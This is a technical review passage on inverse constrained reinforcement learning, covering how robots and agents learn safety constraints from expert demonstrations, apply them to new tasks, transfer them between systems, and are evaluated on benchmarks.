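In a simulated navigation task, two forbidden regions had true penalties of 10 and 100. The algorithm correctly identified both regions even without margins. Its penalty estimates came much closer to the true values after Papadimitriou and Brown specified that the gap between bad and very bad runs was about four times the gap between good and bad runs.

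They also compared it with the soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues on robots that had to stay behind a line:

| Robot | True position of the line | Squared error, demonstrations only | Squared error, ranked groups | Time, demonstrations only | Time, ranked groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 8 | 69.7 | 0.07 | 5.7 hours | 55 minutes |
| Ant | 10 | 103.4 | 0.20 | 6.3 hours | 53 minutes |

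The older method placed the limit close to where the robots started, so its errors are about as large as the distance from there to the line. But the comparison is uneven, because the older method received 200 runs described as good, some of which crossed the line, while the new one received 100 good runs and 100 runs labelled as bad. The large difference is mainly evidence that labels are valuable. The new method was also given the form of the constraint, a single threshold on position.

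All the runs came from trained policies and were grouped by their true penalties. People will sometimes put a run in the wrong group, and the tests don't measure how much that matters. The method also needs recordings of bad runs, which incident reports and near misses could supply without anyone causing a new accident.

### Sorting experts with different limits

Recordings may also come from people who obey different rules. Suppose lorries must stay below 80 km/h and cars below 120. A method that pools recordings of both will infer that 110 km/h is allowed, because many of them show it, and a lorry trained under this constraint could be dangerous. Pooling makes the constraint less strict, which helps when the experts share the same limits but does harm when they don't.

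Qiao and colleagues (2023) sort the recordings by expert without needing labels. In the procedure that Liu and colleagues set out, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Fit a model for each type of expert that estimates how often this type visits each state and takes each action.
2. Assign every recording to the type whose model makes it most probable.
3. Learn a separate feasibility function for each type from its own recordings.
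4. Train a policy for each type under its own constraint, with a bonus for behaviour that is recognisably of that type.

The bonus keeps the policies from drifting together, and their runs help refine the models for the next round.

The sorting relies on differences in behaviour, but these may come from different goals instead of different limits. A courier who delivers to the office and one who delivers to the kitchen behave very differently, even if they follow the same rules. If an algorithm separates them and learns a constraint for each, it learns the office courier's constraint without the evidence that the kitchen is safe, so that constraint becomes over-cautious again. Where designers know which vehicle or operator produced each recording, sorting by that label is safer than using an algorithm to infer the groups.

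The method that Shah and colleagues published in May 2026 handles experts who have different goals but share the same limits. The paths aren't labeled by expert, and the experts' preferences are unknown. The method starts with a guess at each type's preferences and computes the probability that each path came from each type. For example, suppose one type of expert likes grass, the other likes rocks, and the two are equally common. If a path has a probability of 0.3 under the first type's preferences and 0.02 under the second's, the probability that it came from the first type is 0.3/0.32, or 94 percent.

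The path then counts 94 percent towards the first type's preferences and 6 percent towards the second's. After updating both, the algorithm looks for unvisited cells that, if forbidden, would make all the paths together more likely, and it uses Scobee and Sastry's rule to decide when to stop looking. It repeats these steps until the types and the shared constraint stabilize.

On a 5 by 5 grid, Shah and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.027 in the learned constraint, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues'. A second test suggests that sorting the experts was not the main reason. Over 50 simulated datasets with two types of expert, they ran their algorithm once with two types and once with only one:

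| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of inferred constraints that were real | 0.857 | 0.869 |
| Share of real constraints found | 0.935 | 0.955 |
| Share of safe cells wrongly forbidden | 0.022 | 0.021 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between datasets, and the version with one type still did far better than the older methods. Learning the preferences from the data may have helped more than sorting the experts by type. The grid had only two kinds of expert with the same start and goal, so sorting could matter more in a larger problem. The designers have to choose the number of types in advance, and the method handles only hard constraints.

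### Learning from a fixed log

Most of these methods need an environment where a learner can practise, but a hospital or power network may have only a log of past decisions. Quan and colleagues (2024) developed an offline method for this case, using a log that contains some recordings known to come from safe experts and others of unknown safety.

According to Liu and colleagues, the method looks for a policy that would earn more reward than the experts did. If the experts earned as much as the constraints allowed, any such policy must violate a constraint. The method therefore assigns a cost to at least one state-action pair that appears in the policy's behaviour but not in the demonstrations.

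The search works by changing how much weight each logged step receives. Let ρ be the new distribution of steps and ρ_O the distribution in the log. The method maximises

average reward under ρ − b × (difference between ρ and ρ_O)

and requires ρ to be a distribution that some policy could actually produce. The number b controls how far ρ may move away from the log.

The delivery robot has a fast route worth 10 and a slow one worth 6. The expert always takes the slow route, but 30 percent of all trips in the log take the fast one. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference and b is 2, the best new distribution takes the fast route on 76 percent of trips and earns an average of 9.0. Since this is more than the expert's 6, the method infers that the fast route is forbidden. If b is 20, the share rises only to 34 percent. If no logged trip had used the fast route, its share would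 stay at zero for any b, and the method would never learn that the route is forbidden.

An offline method of this kind is fragile for actions that rarely appear in the log. If an action appears in 3 of 10,000 steps and the better policy would use it on 30 percent of steps, each of those 3 records gets a weight of 1,000. A fourth record would reduce each weight to 750. When a better pattern contains several steps that the expert never took, the rewards also don't determine which of them is the violation, so small changes in the data can change which step the method identifies.

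Zhang and colleagues make the more basic objection that recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour may be difficult or dangerous to collect. Their method learns the constraint from safe recordings alone, and it did better than Quan and colleagues' method on the simulated mazes and robots.

To do this, they had to adapt the optimality conditions to a neural network. The exact conditions link every step of a run to the next, while networks usually train on random batches of single steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply an approximate version to each step. The constraint network's output is negative on safe ground and zero at the limit. Training penalises four things:

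- an imbalance between the reward, the constraint and the dynamics at that step
- a positive output where the expert went
- a large multiplier where the limit is not binding
- a large output in either direction

The method computes the multiplier from the constraint network's output instead of solving for it. The multiplier is close to zero deep inside the safe region, reaches half its maximum at the limit, and rises further beyond it. This makes training more stable, but the result no longer satisfies the exact conditions for an optimal path. If designers know the form of the limit, such as a box of unknown size, they can use the learned dynamics with the exact conditions and find the size with a standard solver. In both cases, errors in the dynamics model can cause errors in the constraint.

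### When the reward is unknown too

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning normally relies on knowing the task reward. If a courier always takes the slower of two routes and nobody knows the courier's reward, perhaps the fast route is forbidden, or perhaps the courier prefers the view from the slow one. In general, if a reward r and a cost c explain the demonstrations through the score r − c, then so do r + g and c + g for any function g that keeps the cost from going negative, because

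(r + g) − (c + g) = r − c

More recordings of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity. The ambiguity makes no difference if the agent does the same job in the same place, but it matters a great deal when the task changes. For example, an agent with an urgent parcel should take the fast route if the courier avoided it just for the view on another route, but must still avoid it if it is forbidden.

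Liu and Zhu make the problem solvable by requiring both the reward and the cost to be weighted sums of known features. As Liu and colleagues explain, an outer step adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more likely, and an inner step finds the cost that goes with each reward. Under this assumption, each reward has exactly one matching cost, and the procedure is guaranteed to converge. But that cost may still be wrong. If the designers include "distance from people" among the features of the cost but not the reward, any tendency to keep away from people will look like a safety rule, even if the expert does so only out of shyness.

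Jang and colleagues (2023) use inverse reinforcement learning to learn a total reward and, in the same optimisation, split it into a task part and a remainder, which they treat as the constraint. The task part can use only features that the designers have chosen. The algorithm picks the task part whose policy behaves as much like the expert as possible.

Suppose three routes take 10, 14 and 20 minutes, and their learned total rewards are −16, −14 and −20. A task reward of −1 per minute matches the second and third routes exactly, but gives the first −10 instead of −16. The remainder of −6 suggests that something about the first route is off limits. If the real reason is that the route is steep, the remainder reflects the expert's dislike of hills rather than a constraint, unless the designers included steepness among the task features.

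Jang and colleagues designed the remainder to transfer to other tasks. But as a fixed penalty of 6, it would fail in a task where the first route saved seven minutes instead of four, unless the designers turned it into a cost with its own budget.

Park and colleagues (2019) restrict the reward in another way, by cutting each demonstration into segments and assuming that the expert is heading for a single goal state in each one. A reward this simple leaves fewer other explanations for a detour on the way to the goal, so the detour is better evidence of a constraint. The assumption suits a task with successive goals, such as fetching a cup, filling it and putting it down, but not one in which the expert balances speed against comfort throughout.

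Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only mixtures of what safe experts did, which makes the constraint stricter. When possible, it is better still to record experts where the limit doesn't apply. For example, Scobee and Sastry first learned how people cross a room, then put an obstacle in it. Since the people and their goals stayed the same, any change in behaviour must come from the obstacle.

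## Training the task policy under the learned constraint

A learned constraint scores states and actions, but the agent still needs a policy for its task. Designers can train one by using the constraint as a cost, correcting the agent's actions just before it carries them out, or including an estimate of safety in the value the agent gives each action.

### The constraint as a cost

The most common approach is ordinary constrained reinforcement learning with the learned cost in place of a hand-written one. The designers freeze the constraint network, supply the new task's reward, and train the policy in a simulator with a Lagrange multiplier.

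Training the task policy is easier than inferring the constraint, because the cost no longer changes while the policy is learning. If the multiplier λ is unsteady, the same remedies apply, including PID control. The agent has to find λ again for each task because a penalty of fixed size can fail when the rewards change, as Yue and colleagues showed.

The simulator doesn't have to contain the danger that the expert avoids. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it. The expert has seen the lion and takes the longer bridge. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there on reward alone would learn to take the short bridge, and the lion would eat it in the real world. The learned cost penalizes the agent for stepping onto the short bridge, even though nothing happens to it there in the simulator. The simulator only needs to reproduce whatever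 the constraint network takes as input, which here is the agent's position.

### A budget for a task no expert has shown

For a demonstrated task, the designers can set the budget to the expert's own cost. A new task has no expert, so they need another rule for setting the budget.

If the constraint must never be violated, the budget should be zero, but a network's output is rarely exactly zero even for safe steps. Suppose the network gives careful steps an average cost of 0.002 and a clear violation a cost of 1. A new task of 400 steps would then seem to need a budget of 0.8. But if the agent found a route with an average cost of 0.001 per step, the route would use only 0.4, and the agent could commit one clear violation in 40 percent of its runs and still be within the budget on average.

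A safer rule is to choose a cut-off, such as 0.05, that nearly all steps in held-out demonstrations stay below. The designers count anything below the cut-off as zero and set the budget to zero. If the agent then can't do the task at all, either the constraint is too strict or the task requires breaking the limit, and someone has to find out which.

A soft limit needs a positive budget in the units of the learned cost. If several experts respected the same limit on different tasks, the highest of their average costs must be within the true budget. For example, if three couriers average 0.05, 0.12 and 0.2 per trip, a budget of 0.2 is reasonable for a fourth route, provided the learned cost is accurate and the 0.2 comes from enough trips to be reliable. The true budget may be higher, but the demonstrations give no evidence of that. Even with a good budget, the known guarantees for new tasks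 hold only on average.

### Correcting actions at run time

A filter can be used with a policy that may have been trained without regard to safety. At each step, the policy outputs an action, and the filter replaces it with the nearest acceptable one.

Many filters in robotics use a control barrier function. This is a function B of the state that is zero or positive in a safe region and negative outside it. An action is acceptable if

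(rate of change of B) + αB ≥ 0

where α is a positive number. B may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. The condition also requires that some acceptable action exists in every state of the region. In many mechanical systems, the rate of change depends linearly on the action, and finding the nearest acceptable action is then a quadratic program that a computer can solve at every step.

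Suppose a car can brake at up to 5 m/s² and is d metres from a wall at speed v. It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is B = d − v²/10. If the car brakes at rate u, B changes at the rate −v + vu/5. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≥ 5 − 5B/v. At 20 m/s, this gives:

| Distance to the wall | B | Least braking the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 | None |
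| 50 m | 10 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

The filter does nothing beyond 60 metres, then requires steadily harder braking as the car approaches. A larger α would let the car get closer before the filter intervened.

Here the barrier function came from knowing that the wall was the danger. In October 2025, Yang and Sibai showed how to train one when nobody has specified the danger, in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They start with a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety, and with experts who follow it except where it would be dangerous. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

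1. Run the reference controller from random starting points, and use the constraint network to label each state it visits as safe or unsafe.
2. Train a second network as the barrier function. It should be positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, and should not fall too fast on steps that stay within the safe states.
3. Run the reference controller again with this filter in place.
4. Update the constraint network to separate these filtered runs from the expert's.

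The filtered controller therefore serves the same purpose as constrained reinforcement learning in other inference methods. It was tested on four simulated systems and compared with a barrier function trained on the true safety labels. The table gives percentages of runs.

| System | Collisions, learned constraint | Successes, learned constraint | Collisions, true labels | Successes, true labels |
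|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 | 80.6 | 0 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 | 98.0 |

The learned constraint worked nearly as well as the true labels for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor, which has the most complicated state. With two older methods that also learn barrier functions from demonstrations, the quadrotor crashed in 66 and 75 percent of runs.

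Some of the quadrotor's crashes occurred because Yang and Sibai, to save time, trained the barrier function only in the last round. In earlier rounds, they searched a grid of possible actions for those whose next state the constraint allowed, and took the one closest to the reference controller's action. When they trained the barrier function in every round, training took about a quarter longer and the collision rate fell to 9.3 percent.

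They also tried using this grid search as the final filter, with no barrier function. The quadrotor then crashed in 32 percent of runs with a coarse grid and 24 percent with a fine one. The fine grid took about seven times as long to run as the barrier function.

The method needs a model of the system's dynamics, in training and at run time, to predict how each action will change B. If the experts depart from the reference controller for reasons other than safety, the constraint will be too strict. Results depend heavily on the threshold for labelling a state unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four systems. A neural network learns the barrier function from samples, so the function lacks the guarantee that a proven one would have.

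### Safety inside the action values

SafeQIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros, February 2026) builds safety into the action values, which are the critic's estimates of how much reward will follow each action. It has no budget or multiplier.

The algorithm trains a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability p(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations and not from the agent's own runs. The agent then learns from a mixed reward:

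p(s) × r(s, a) + (1 − p(s)) × log p(s)

The agent gets almost the full task reward in a familiar state and mostly a penalty in an unfamiliar one. If the task reward is 1, the mixed reward is 0.89 when p is 0.9, 0.15 when p is 0.5, and −1.97 when p is 0.1. Action values include future rewards, so an action that leads back to familiar states has a higher value than one that leads further away, which gives an agent that has strayed an incentive to return.

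A second mechanism discourages high value estimates in unfamiliar states. The algorithm finds the closest demonstrated state and uses the estimated value of the expert's action there as a limit. Suppose that action earned a reward of 1, the next demonstrated step has an estimated value of 20, and the discount factor is 0.99. The limit is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. If the agent values an action in the unfamiliar state at 50, training pulls that estimate down towards 20.8. This mechanism does not change estimates below the limit. How strongly it pulls depends on how unfamiliar the state is.

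Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. They recorded 40 demonstrations of each task from people using a keyboard and trained each method three times. Each cell in the table gives the average reward followed by the average cost per run.

| Task | People | No constraint | SafeQIL | Variational constraint inference | Imitation |
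|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 |
| Point robot, circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 |
| Car, press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 |
| Car, push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 92 percent compared with an unconstrained agent, and its cost was lower than that of Anwar and colleagues' method on all four tasks. The variational method was safer on the circle and button tasks, but it was worse than the unconstrained agent on the goal task.

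These results are poor compared with people's. The people had no violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. SafeQIL's reward was negative on both car tasks, so it did not learn to do them. Its cost on the button task had a standard deviation of 73 across the three training runs, larger than the average cost.

In further tests on the goal task, the cost rose from 34 to 45 without the penalty for unfamiliar states. Without the limit on action values, the average cost was 29, slightly lower than with the full algorithm, but it varied much more between runs. Each version was run only three times, so this is weak evidence that the limit helps.

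More demonstrations made almost every method worse. When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the dataset for the goal task from 40 to 320 demonstrations, SafeQIL's average cost plus one standard deviation rose slightly above that of the agent with no constraint. They suspect that the demonstrators' strategies changed between recording sessions, so the data paired similar states with conflicting actions. If they are right, designers should check whether recordings are consistent before adding them.

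The discriminator measures familiarity, which is only a rough guide to safety. It would give a low score to a harmless terrace that no courier visited, just as an over-cautious constraint would.

### What can go wrong during training

A learned cost doesn't stop an agent from exceeding the budget during training, because the multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded it. These violations are harmless in a simulator but could cause harm if the agent trains in a crowded corridor.

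SafeQIL has a similar problem because its agent starts training in the environment before the discriminator has learned to tell familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

A filter can prevent violations from the first step, because it corrects actions before the robot carries them out. This makes it the best of the three for learning on a real robot, if the designers know the dynamics and the constraint is accurate. However, Yang and Sibai tested their filter with fixed controllers. A learning agent tries more unusual actions and could reach states where the barrier function is less reliable.

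Freezing the constraint creates another risk. If the constraint wrongly allows a shortcut, no later update will correct the error, and an agent optimizing a new reward may be the first to find the shortcut. The constraint is least reliable in states that neither the experts nor the earlier learners visited, and a new task may lead the agent into those states.

### Why the constraint includes more than the danger

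As the wet road example showed, a learned constraint forbids every state from which an accident is unavoidable, as well as the accident itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* calls the states where the accident has happened the failure set, and all the forbidden states together the backward reachable tube.

A driver who never hits a wall also never enters the tube, the set of states from which hitting the wall is certain. Forbidding the wall and forbidding the whole tube therefore lead to the same best driving, so safe demonstrations can't show which of the two constraints the driver had in mind.

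They then prove that the usual inference procedure finds the tube. Suppose the learner starts with no constraint and has an entropy bonus, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert has the same bonus and visits every state outside the tube. The best classifier for telling their states apart gives each state the score

log(learner's share of visits / expert's share of visits)

If the learner spends 2 percent of its time in a state and the expert spends 1 percent, the score is 0.69. The expert spends no time inside the tube, so the score there is infinite. After only one round, the states with an infinite score are therefore exactly those in the tube.

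Real experts don't visit every safe state, so in practice the classifier will forbid some safe states as well as the tube. The theorem also assumes that the classifier can give any state any score. A method that selects the smallest constraint that explains the driving, such as Scobee and Sastry's, could forbid only the wall, because that is enough.

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars steering around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed them off course. One car could change speed and direction about twice as quickly as the other. For each car, they trained experts on about 200 pairs of start and goal positions and used Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to infer a constraint. They also computed each car's true tube with a standard solver.

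The learned constraints closely resembled the true tubes. The tube was only slightly larger than the obstacle for the agile car and noticeably larger for the other car. There were some errors, which the paper attributes to parts of the state space that the demonstrations didn't cover well.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Expert Demonstrations for Reinforcement Learning* also argues that learning the tube should make later training faster, because it rules out many policies in advance. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop. If only hitting the wall is penalised, a car that fails to brake receives the penalty two seconds after its mistake, and the algorithm has to work out which earlier action caused the crash. Penalising the whole tube means the car receives the penalty as soon as it comes within 40 metres of the wall. The argument is plausible, but the paper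 doesn't test it.

### One constraint, two cars

The disadvantage of learning the tube is that it depends on the dynamics of the system that produced the data. For example, a car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres, and one that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres.

A constraint learned from the car with weaker brakes is too strict for the car with stronger brakes, which would have to stay 15 metres further from the wall than necessary. Retraining the policy can't fix this, because the constraint forbids the car from entering those 15 metres. The car stays safe, but it may be unable to do a task that requires driving closer to the wall.

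In the other direction, the constraint is too lax. It allows the car with weaker brakes to travel at 20 m/s when it is 30 metres from the wall, even though a crash is already certain. If designers copy the other car's policy, and under that policy the car doesn't brake until 25 metres, the car with weaker brakes will hit the wall at about 12 m/s. A filter that only checks whether the constraint allows the next state would also react too late.

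The outcome is better if the designers train a new policy for the weaker car, in an accurate simulator and with a cost budget of zero. If the car starts braking as hard as it can 35 metres from the wall, it enters the forbidden region at about 8 metres, still moving at 11.5 m/s, and incurs a cost. To avoid any cost, it must start braking by 40 metres. The agent therefore learns the correct stopping distance even though the constraint doesn't specify it.

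Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a constraint learned from a system so agile that its tube is just the failure set. They say a constraint learned from a moderately agile system would make a less agile one over-cautious, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions, under which the less agile system has the larger tube. Any state where the less agile system can stay safe is also safe for the more agile one, so the learned constraint doesn't forbid any of the less agile system's safe states, as in the braking example.

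With retraining and a hard limit, a constraint learned from a more capable system works for a less capable one, but a constraint learned from a less capable system makes a more capable one unnecessarily cautious. Qadri and colleagues derived their conclusions about transfer mathematically and did not test them in experiments.

### Transfers between robots

Anwar and colleagues had already transferred a constraint between robots in 2021, with good results. They took the constraint from their simulated ant, which had to stay on one side of a line, and used it to train the same ant with two legs disabled. They also used it to train a simple point robot that earned reward for moving anticlockwise in a large circle, part of which lay beyond the line.

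Both new agents matched an expert's reward and safety. The constraints from a plain classifier and an adapted imitation method were too restrictive. Agents trained under them never crossed the line, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the line, even though crossing it ended the run.

This success is consistent with the later theory. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly used agile systems, whose tubes are hardly larger than their failure sets. A walking robot that can stop within a short distance only has to avoid the line itself, and any robot can use a constraint that encodes little more than the line's position. The ant with disabled legs was also less capable than the original, which favours transfer. Both new agents trained their own policies, so they could learn how early to stop.

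The choice of inputs also helped. The point robot has no legs, so Anwar and colleagues trained a version of the constraint that used only the ant's position. This version can't represent a stopping distance that grows with speed. If some drivers drive slowly up to a wall while others brake from 20 m/s, a constraint on position alone will forbid only the wall, which is the same for every car. The new agent gets no early warning, but it can learn when to brake by retraining. If all the drivers stay 40 metres from the wall, the constraint will forbid that whole 40-metre strip, even to a car that is barely moving.

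Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics. This suits a danger with a fixed location but would work badly for a limit on speed itself.

### When nobody knows how the dynamics will change

Retraining requires a good simulator of the new system. Designers often know only that the real world will differ somewhat from their simulator, perhaps because of worn brakes or a wet road. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy that met its constraints in training can easily violate them in such conditions. This can happen even when the constraint is correct, because the policy relied on the simulator's dynamics to stay within it.

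In *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024), Xu and Liu show that a mismatch between the training and real environments can also make the inferred constraint much less reliable and lead to unsafe behaviour. They train the agent against a second policy whose actions imitate the effect of wrong dynamics. The agent learns to do its task safely despite this interference, and the algorithm adjusts the constraint until the agent's behaviour matches the expert's.

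For example, suppose the simulator's car brakes at 8 m/s², but the opponent can weaken the brakes to 5 m/s². If the car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s, a policy that has to stay safe against this opponent must start braking at least 40 metres away. The same policy will be safe in a real car that brakes at any rate between 5 and 8 m/s². If the real car brakes at 8 m/s², it needs only 25 metres to stop, so the policy will have started braking 15 metres earlier than necessary.

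According to Liu and colleagues, this method did better than earlier ones on a half-cheetah, an ant and a walking robot, under noise that was fully random, partly random or deliberately harmful. These results don't contradict the finding about backward reachable tubes, because the method prepares the agent for a range of systems and makes it more cautious, but doesn't produce a constraint that is right for every system. If the real brakes could slow the car at only 3 m/s², it would need 67 metres to stop, and training against the weaker opponent would not have prepared it for that.

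Liu and colleagues add that the method deals only with changes in dynamics, while a new task may also change the rewards and therefore where the agent goes. When designers know what will change, such as the weight of the next car model, it is better to retrain the policy in a simulator of that car. An opponent is more useful for changes they can't predict but can bound.

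## Testing a learned constraint, from simulation to real use

Counting an agent's violations requires knowing the true limit, but designers usually learn a constraint because nobody could write the limit down. Researchers get around this by inventing a limit, training an expert that obeys it, and hiding the limit from the method they are testing. They can then count how often the new agent breaks it. Most of the evidence about learned constraints comes from these tests.

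### The benchmark and its measures

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave the field its first common set of tests, including simulated robots that Hugessen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used. In five of its tasks, a robot must stay on one side of a line. The half-cheetah, the ant and a two-legged walker may go no further back than a position of −3, a swimming robot may go no further forward than 0.5, and a cart balancing a pole may go no further left than −0.015. Every task favours crossing the line. For example, the first three robots can move backwards more easily than forwards, and the cart earns up to ten times as much reward per step on the left as on the right. Liu and colleagues list later additions, including limits on walking speed and leg movement.

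Two more tasks use recordings of traffic on German motorways, cut into 3,041 scenes. The agent drives one car to a destination while the other cars follow their recorded paths. In one task the car must stay below 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and in the other it must keep at least 20 metres from other cars.

The benchmark has two measures. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent breaks the limit at least once. The feasible reward is the reward the agent collects before its first violation. Suppose three robots could each earn 1 per step by walking, in runs of 1,000 steps:

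| Behaviour | Violation rate | Feasible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walks, and crosses the line at step 900 of every run | 100% | About 900 |
| Walks, and crosses the line at step 10 of every second run | 50% | About 505 |
| Never moves | 0% | 0 |

A fair comparison needs both numbers, because the robot that never moves has the best violation rate, while the one with the best feasible reward breaks the limit every time. Feasible reward has a slightly different meaning in the paper's tables, where it is the reward from runs without any violation. By that definition, the robot that crosses the limit at step 900 would earn no feasible reward.

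### Scores from 2022 to 2026

The original comparison covered four methods: an adapted imitation method that adds a penalty to the reward, a plain classifier, the maximum-entropy method of Malik, Anwar and colleagues, and the variational method, which learns a distribution over constraints. Each cell gives the violation rate in percent, then the feasible reward.

| Task | Imitation | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
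|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 / 3,480 | 47 / 870 | 40 / 3,020 | 0 / 3,810 |
| Ant | 0 / 7,210 | 0 / 12,000 | 0 / 8,550 | 2 / 13,700 |
| Cart and pole | 100 / 0.9 | 58 / 5.7 | 73 / 1.0 | 39 / 6.6 |
| Walker | 0 / 28 | 0 / 49 | 19 / 127 | 7 / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42 / 578 | 84 / 142 | 88 / 64 | 59 / 191 |
| Motorway, speed | 14 / −19 | 33 / −0.3 | 31 / 1.0 | 24 / −0.9 |
| Motorway, gap | 19 / −17 | 33 / 3.8 | 41 / 2.2 | 31 / 4.6 |

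The variational method had the highest feasible reward on four of the seven tasks, but it broke the two motorway limits in 24 and 31 percent of runs. The motorway rewards also varied too much for the ranking of methods to be very reliable. On the gap task, the variational method's reward averaged 4.6, with a standard deviation of 11.7.

All four methods did badly with the cart, each averaging a total reward below 10. A cart earns 0.1 per step anywhere to the right of zero, so it could earn 10 by balancing there for all 100 steps, without coming near the limit.

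In 2024, Hugessen and colleagues improved on the maximum-entropy method's results for the five robots. The latest scores come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested five robot tasks from the extended set in October 2026. Their agents broke the limit on the ant's speed in 3 of every 1,000 steps, on its joint movement in 15, on the hopper's foot angle in 18, on the half-cheetah's position in 54 and on the walker's speed in 74. An imitation method broke the walker's limit in only 38 of every 1,000 steps, but earned much less reward.

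These numbers are counts of steps, so they aren't comparable with the older violation rates. An average of 54 steps in 1,000 could mean a short violation in every run, which would be a rate of 100 percent on the older measure. It could also mean that about one run in 18 took place entirely beyond the line, a rate of less than 6 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested part of their method, the optimality conditions on the expert's own steps, on the original half-cheetah task. This partial version had fewer violations and a higher feasible reward than the classifier and the maximum-entropy method, and did about as well as the imitation method. Those three older methods also used extra data collected through practice in the environment.

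### What the benchmark leaves out

Every hidden limit is a threshold on a single quantity. The ant's state has 113 numbers, but its position limit depends on only one of them. Building this into a method makes the problem much easier. When Zhang and colleagues specified that the half-cheetah's limit was a line, a standard solver needed only one expert run to place it at −2.98, almost exactly right. Real limits, such as the safe gap when merging onto a motorway, are often more complicated, and Liu and colleagues list constraints that change with the circumstances as an open problem.

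The motorway limits are also not very good safety rules. The benchmark's designers tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, but in many scenes the agent's car started out faster than that, so a violation was unavoidable. For the gap to the car in front, they considered the common two-second rule, which means 60 metres at the average speed of about 30 metres per second. But with a limit of 40 or 60 metres, even an agent that knew the limit often drove off the road to keep its distance. They settled on 20 metres, or two-thirds of a second at that speed, so an agent could get a perfect score while tailgating. The tested methods also had trouble preventing collisions, especially under the gap limit.

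The experts are mostly agents trained under the true limit with a Lagrange multiplier, and the standard dataset leaves out any run that broke that limit. Even in the motorway tasks, people drove only the surrounding cars. Fewer tests use human demonstrations, which are less consistent. For example, Scobee and Sastry used recordings of people walking, and Papadopoulos and Vouros used demonstrations from people at a keyboard.

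A low violation rate can also come from an agent that does very little. The imitation method's walker never broke the limit, but its feasible reward was 28, compared with 127 for the maximum-entropy method. A run ends when the walker falls over, so a walker that falls early never reaches the limit. On the motorway, the imitation method had the fewest violations but by far the lowest rewards, and its car left the road much more often than the other methods' cars.

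The same thing happened in one of Zhang and colleagues' mazes. An imitation policy spent 0.1 percent of its time in forbidden areas, but it reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points. A planner that used their learned constraint reached the goal from about 18, but spent 8.5 percent of its time in forbidden areas.

Even an agent that is safe and successful may have learned the wrong constraint. The benchmark includes four small grids on which researchers can compare the learned map of forbidden cells with the true one. Most of the methods produced policies that matched the expert's well, but their maps were very different from the true ones and usually marked too many cells as forbidden. Two of the methods used penalties to keep the constraint small, but these penalties had only a limited effect.

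### A test procedure

Testing in a simulator with a known constraint, similar to the one to be learned, can fill most of these gaps. Each test should compare an agent trained with no constraint, one trained with the true constraint and one trained with the learned constraint. The test is too easy if the agent with no constraint stays safe, and too hard if the agent with the true constraint can't do the task. The benchmark's designers chose their thresholds by comparing agents in this way.

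An agent with no violations in 100 runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. Researchers should also train several policies from scratch, because a single policy may be safe by luck.

**New tasks.** The constraint should work for tasks that no expert demonstrated. *ILCL* is a good model for testing this. It used 10 new environments for one type of task and 4 for each of two others, and trained a new policy in each. It then varied the starting points or goals over 1,000 runs, and counted a run as a failure if it broke the true limit at any step.

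**Tempting rewards.** Some of the new tasks should reward the agent for breaking the limit. In the locomotion tests of *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that earned more reward broke the speed limit more often, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.81 depending on the method. For a limit on tilting, the correlations were between −0.27 and 0.22. So a task that rewards fast walking is a demanding test of a speed limit, but not of a tilt limit.

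Designers can place a bonus in a forbidden area and raise it in steps, for example to 2, 10 and 100 times what the expert could have gained there. An agent with a hard limit should stay out however large the bonus is. If it goes in once the bonus is large enough, the constraint is working only as a fixed penalty, like those that failed in Yue and colleagues' tests.

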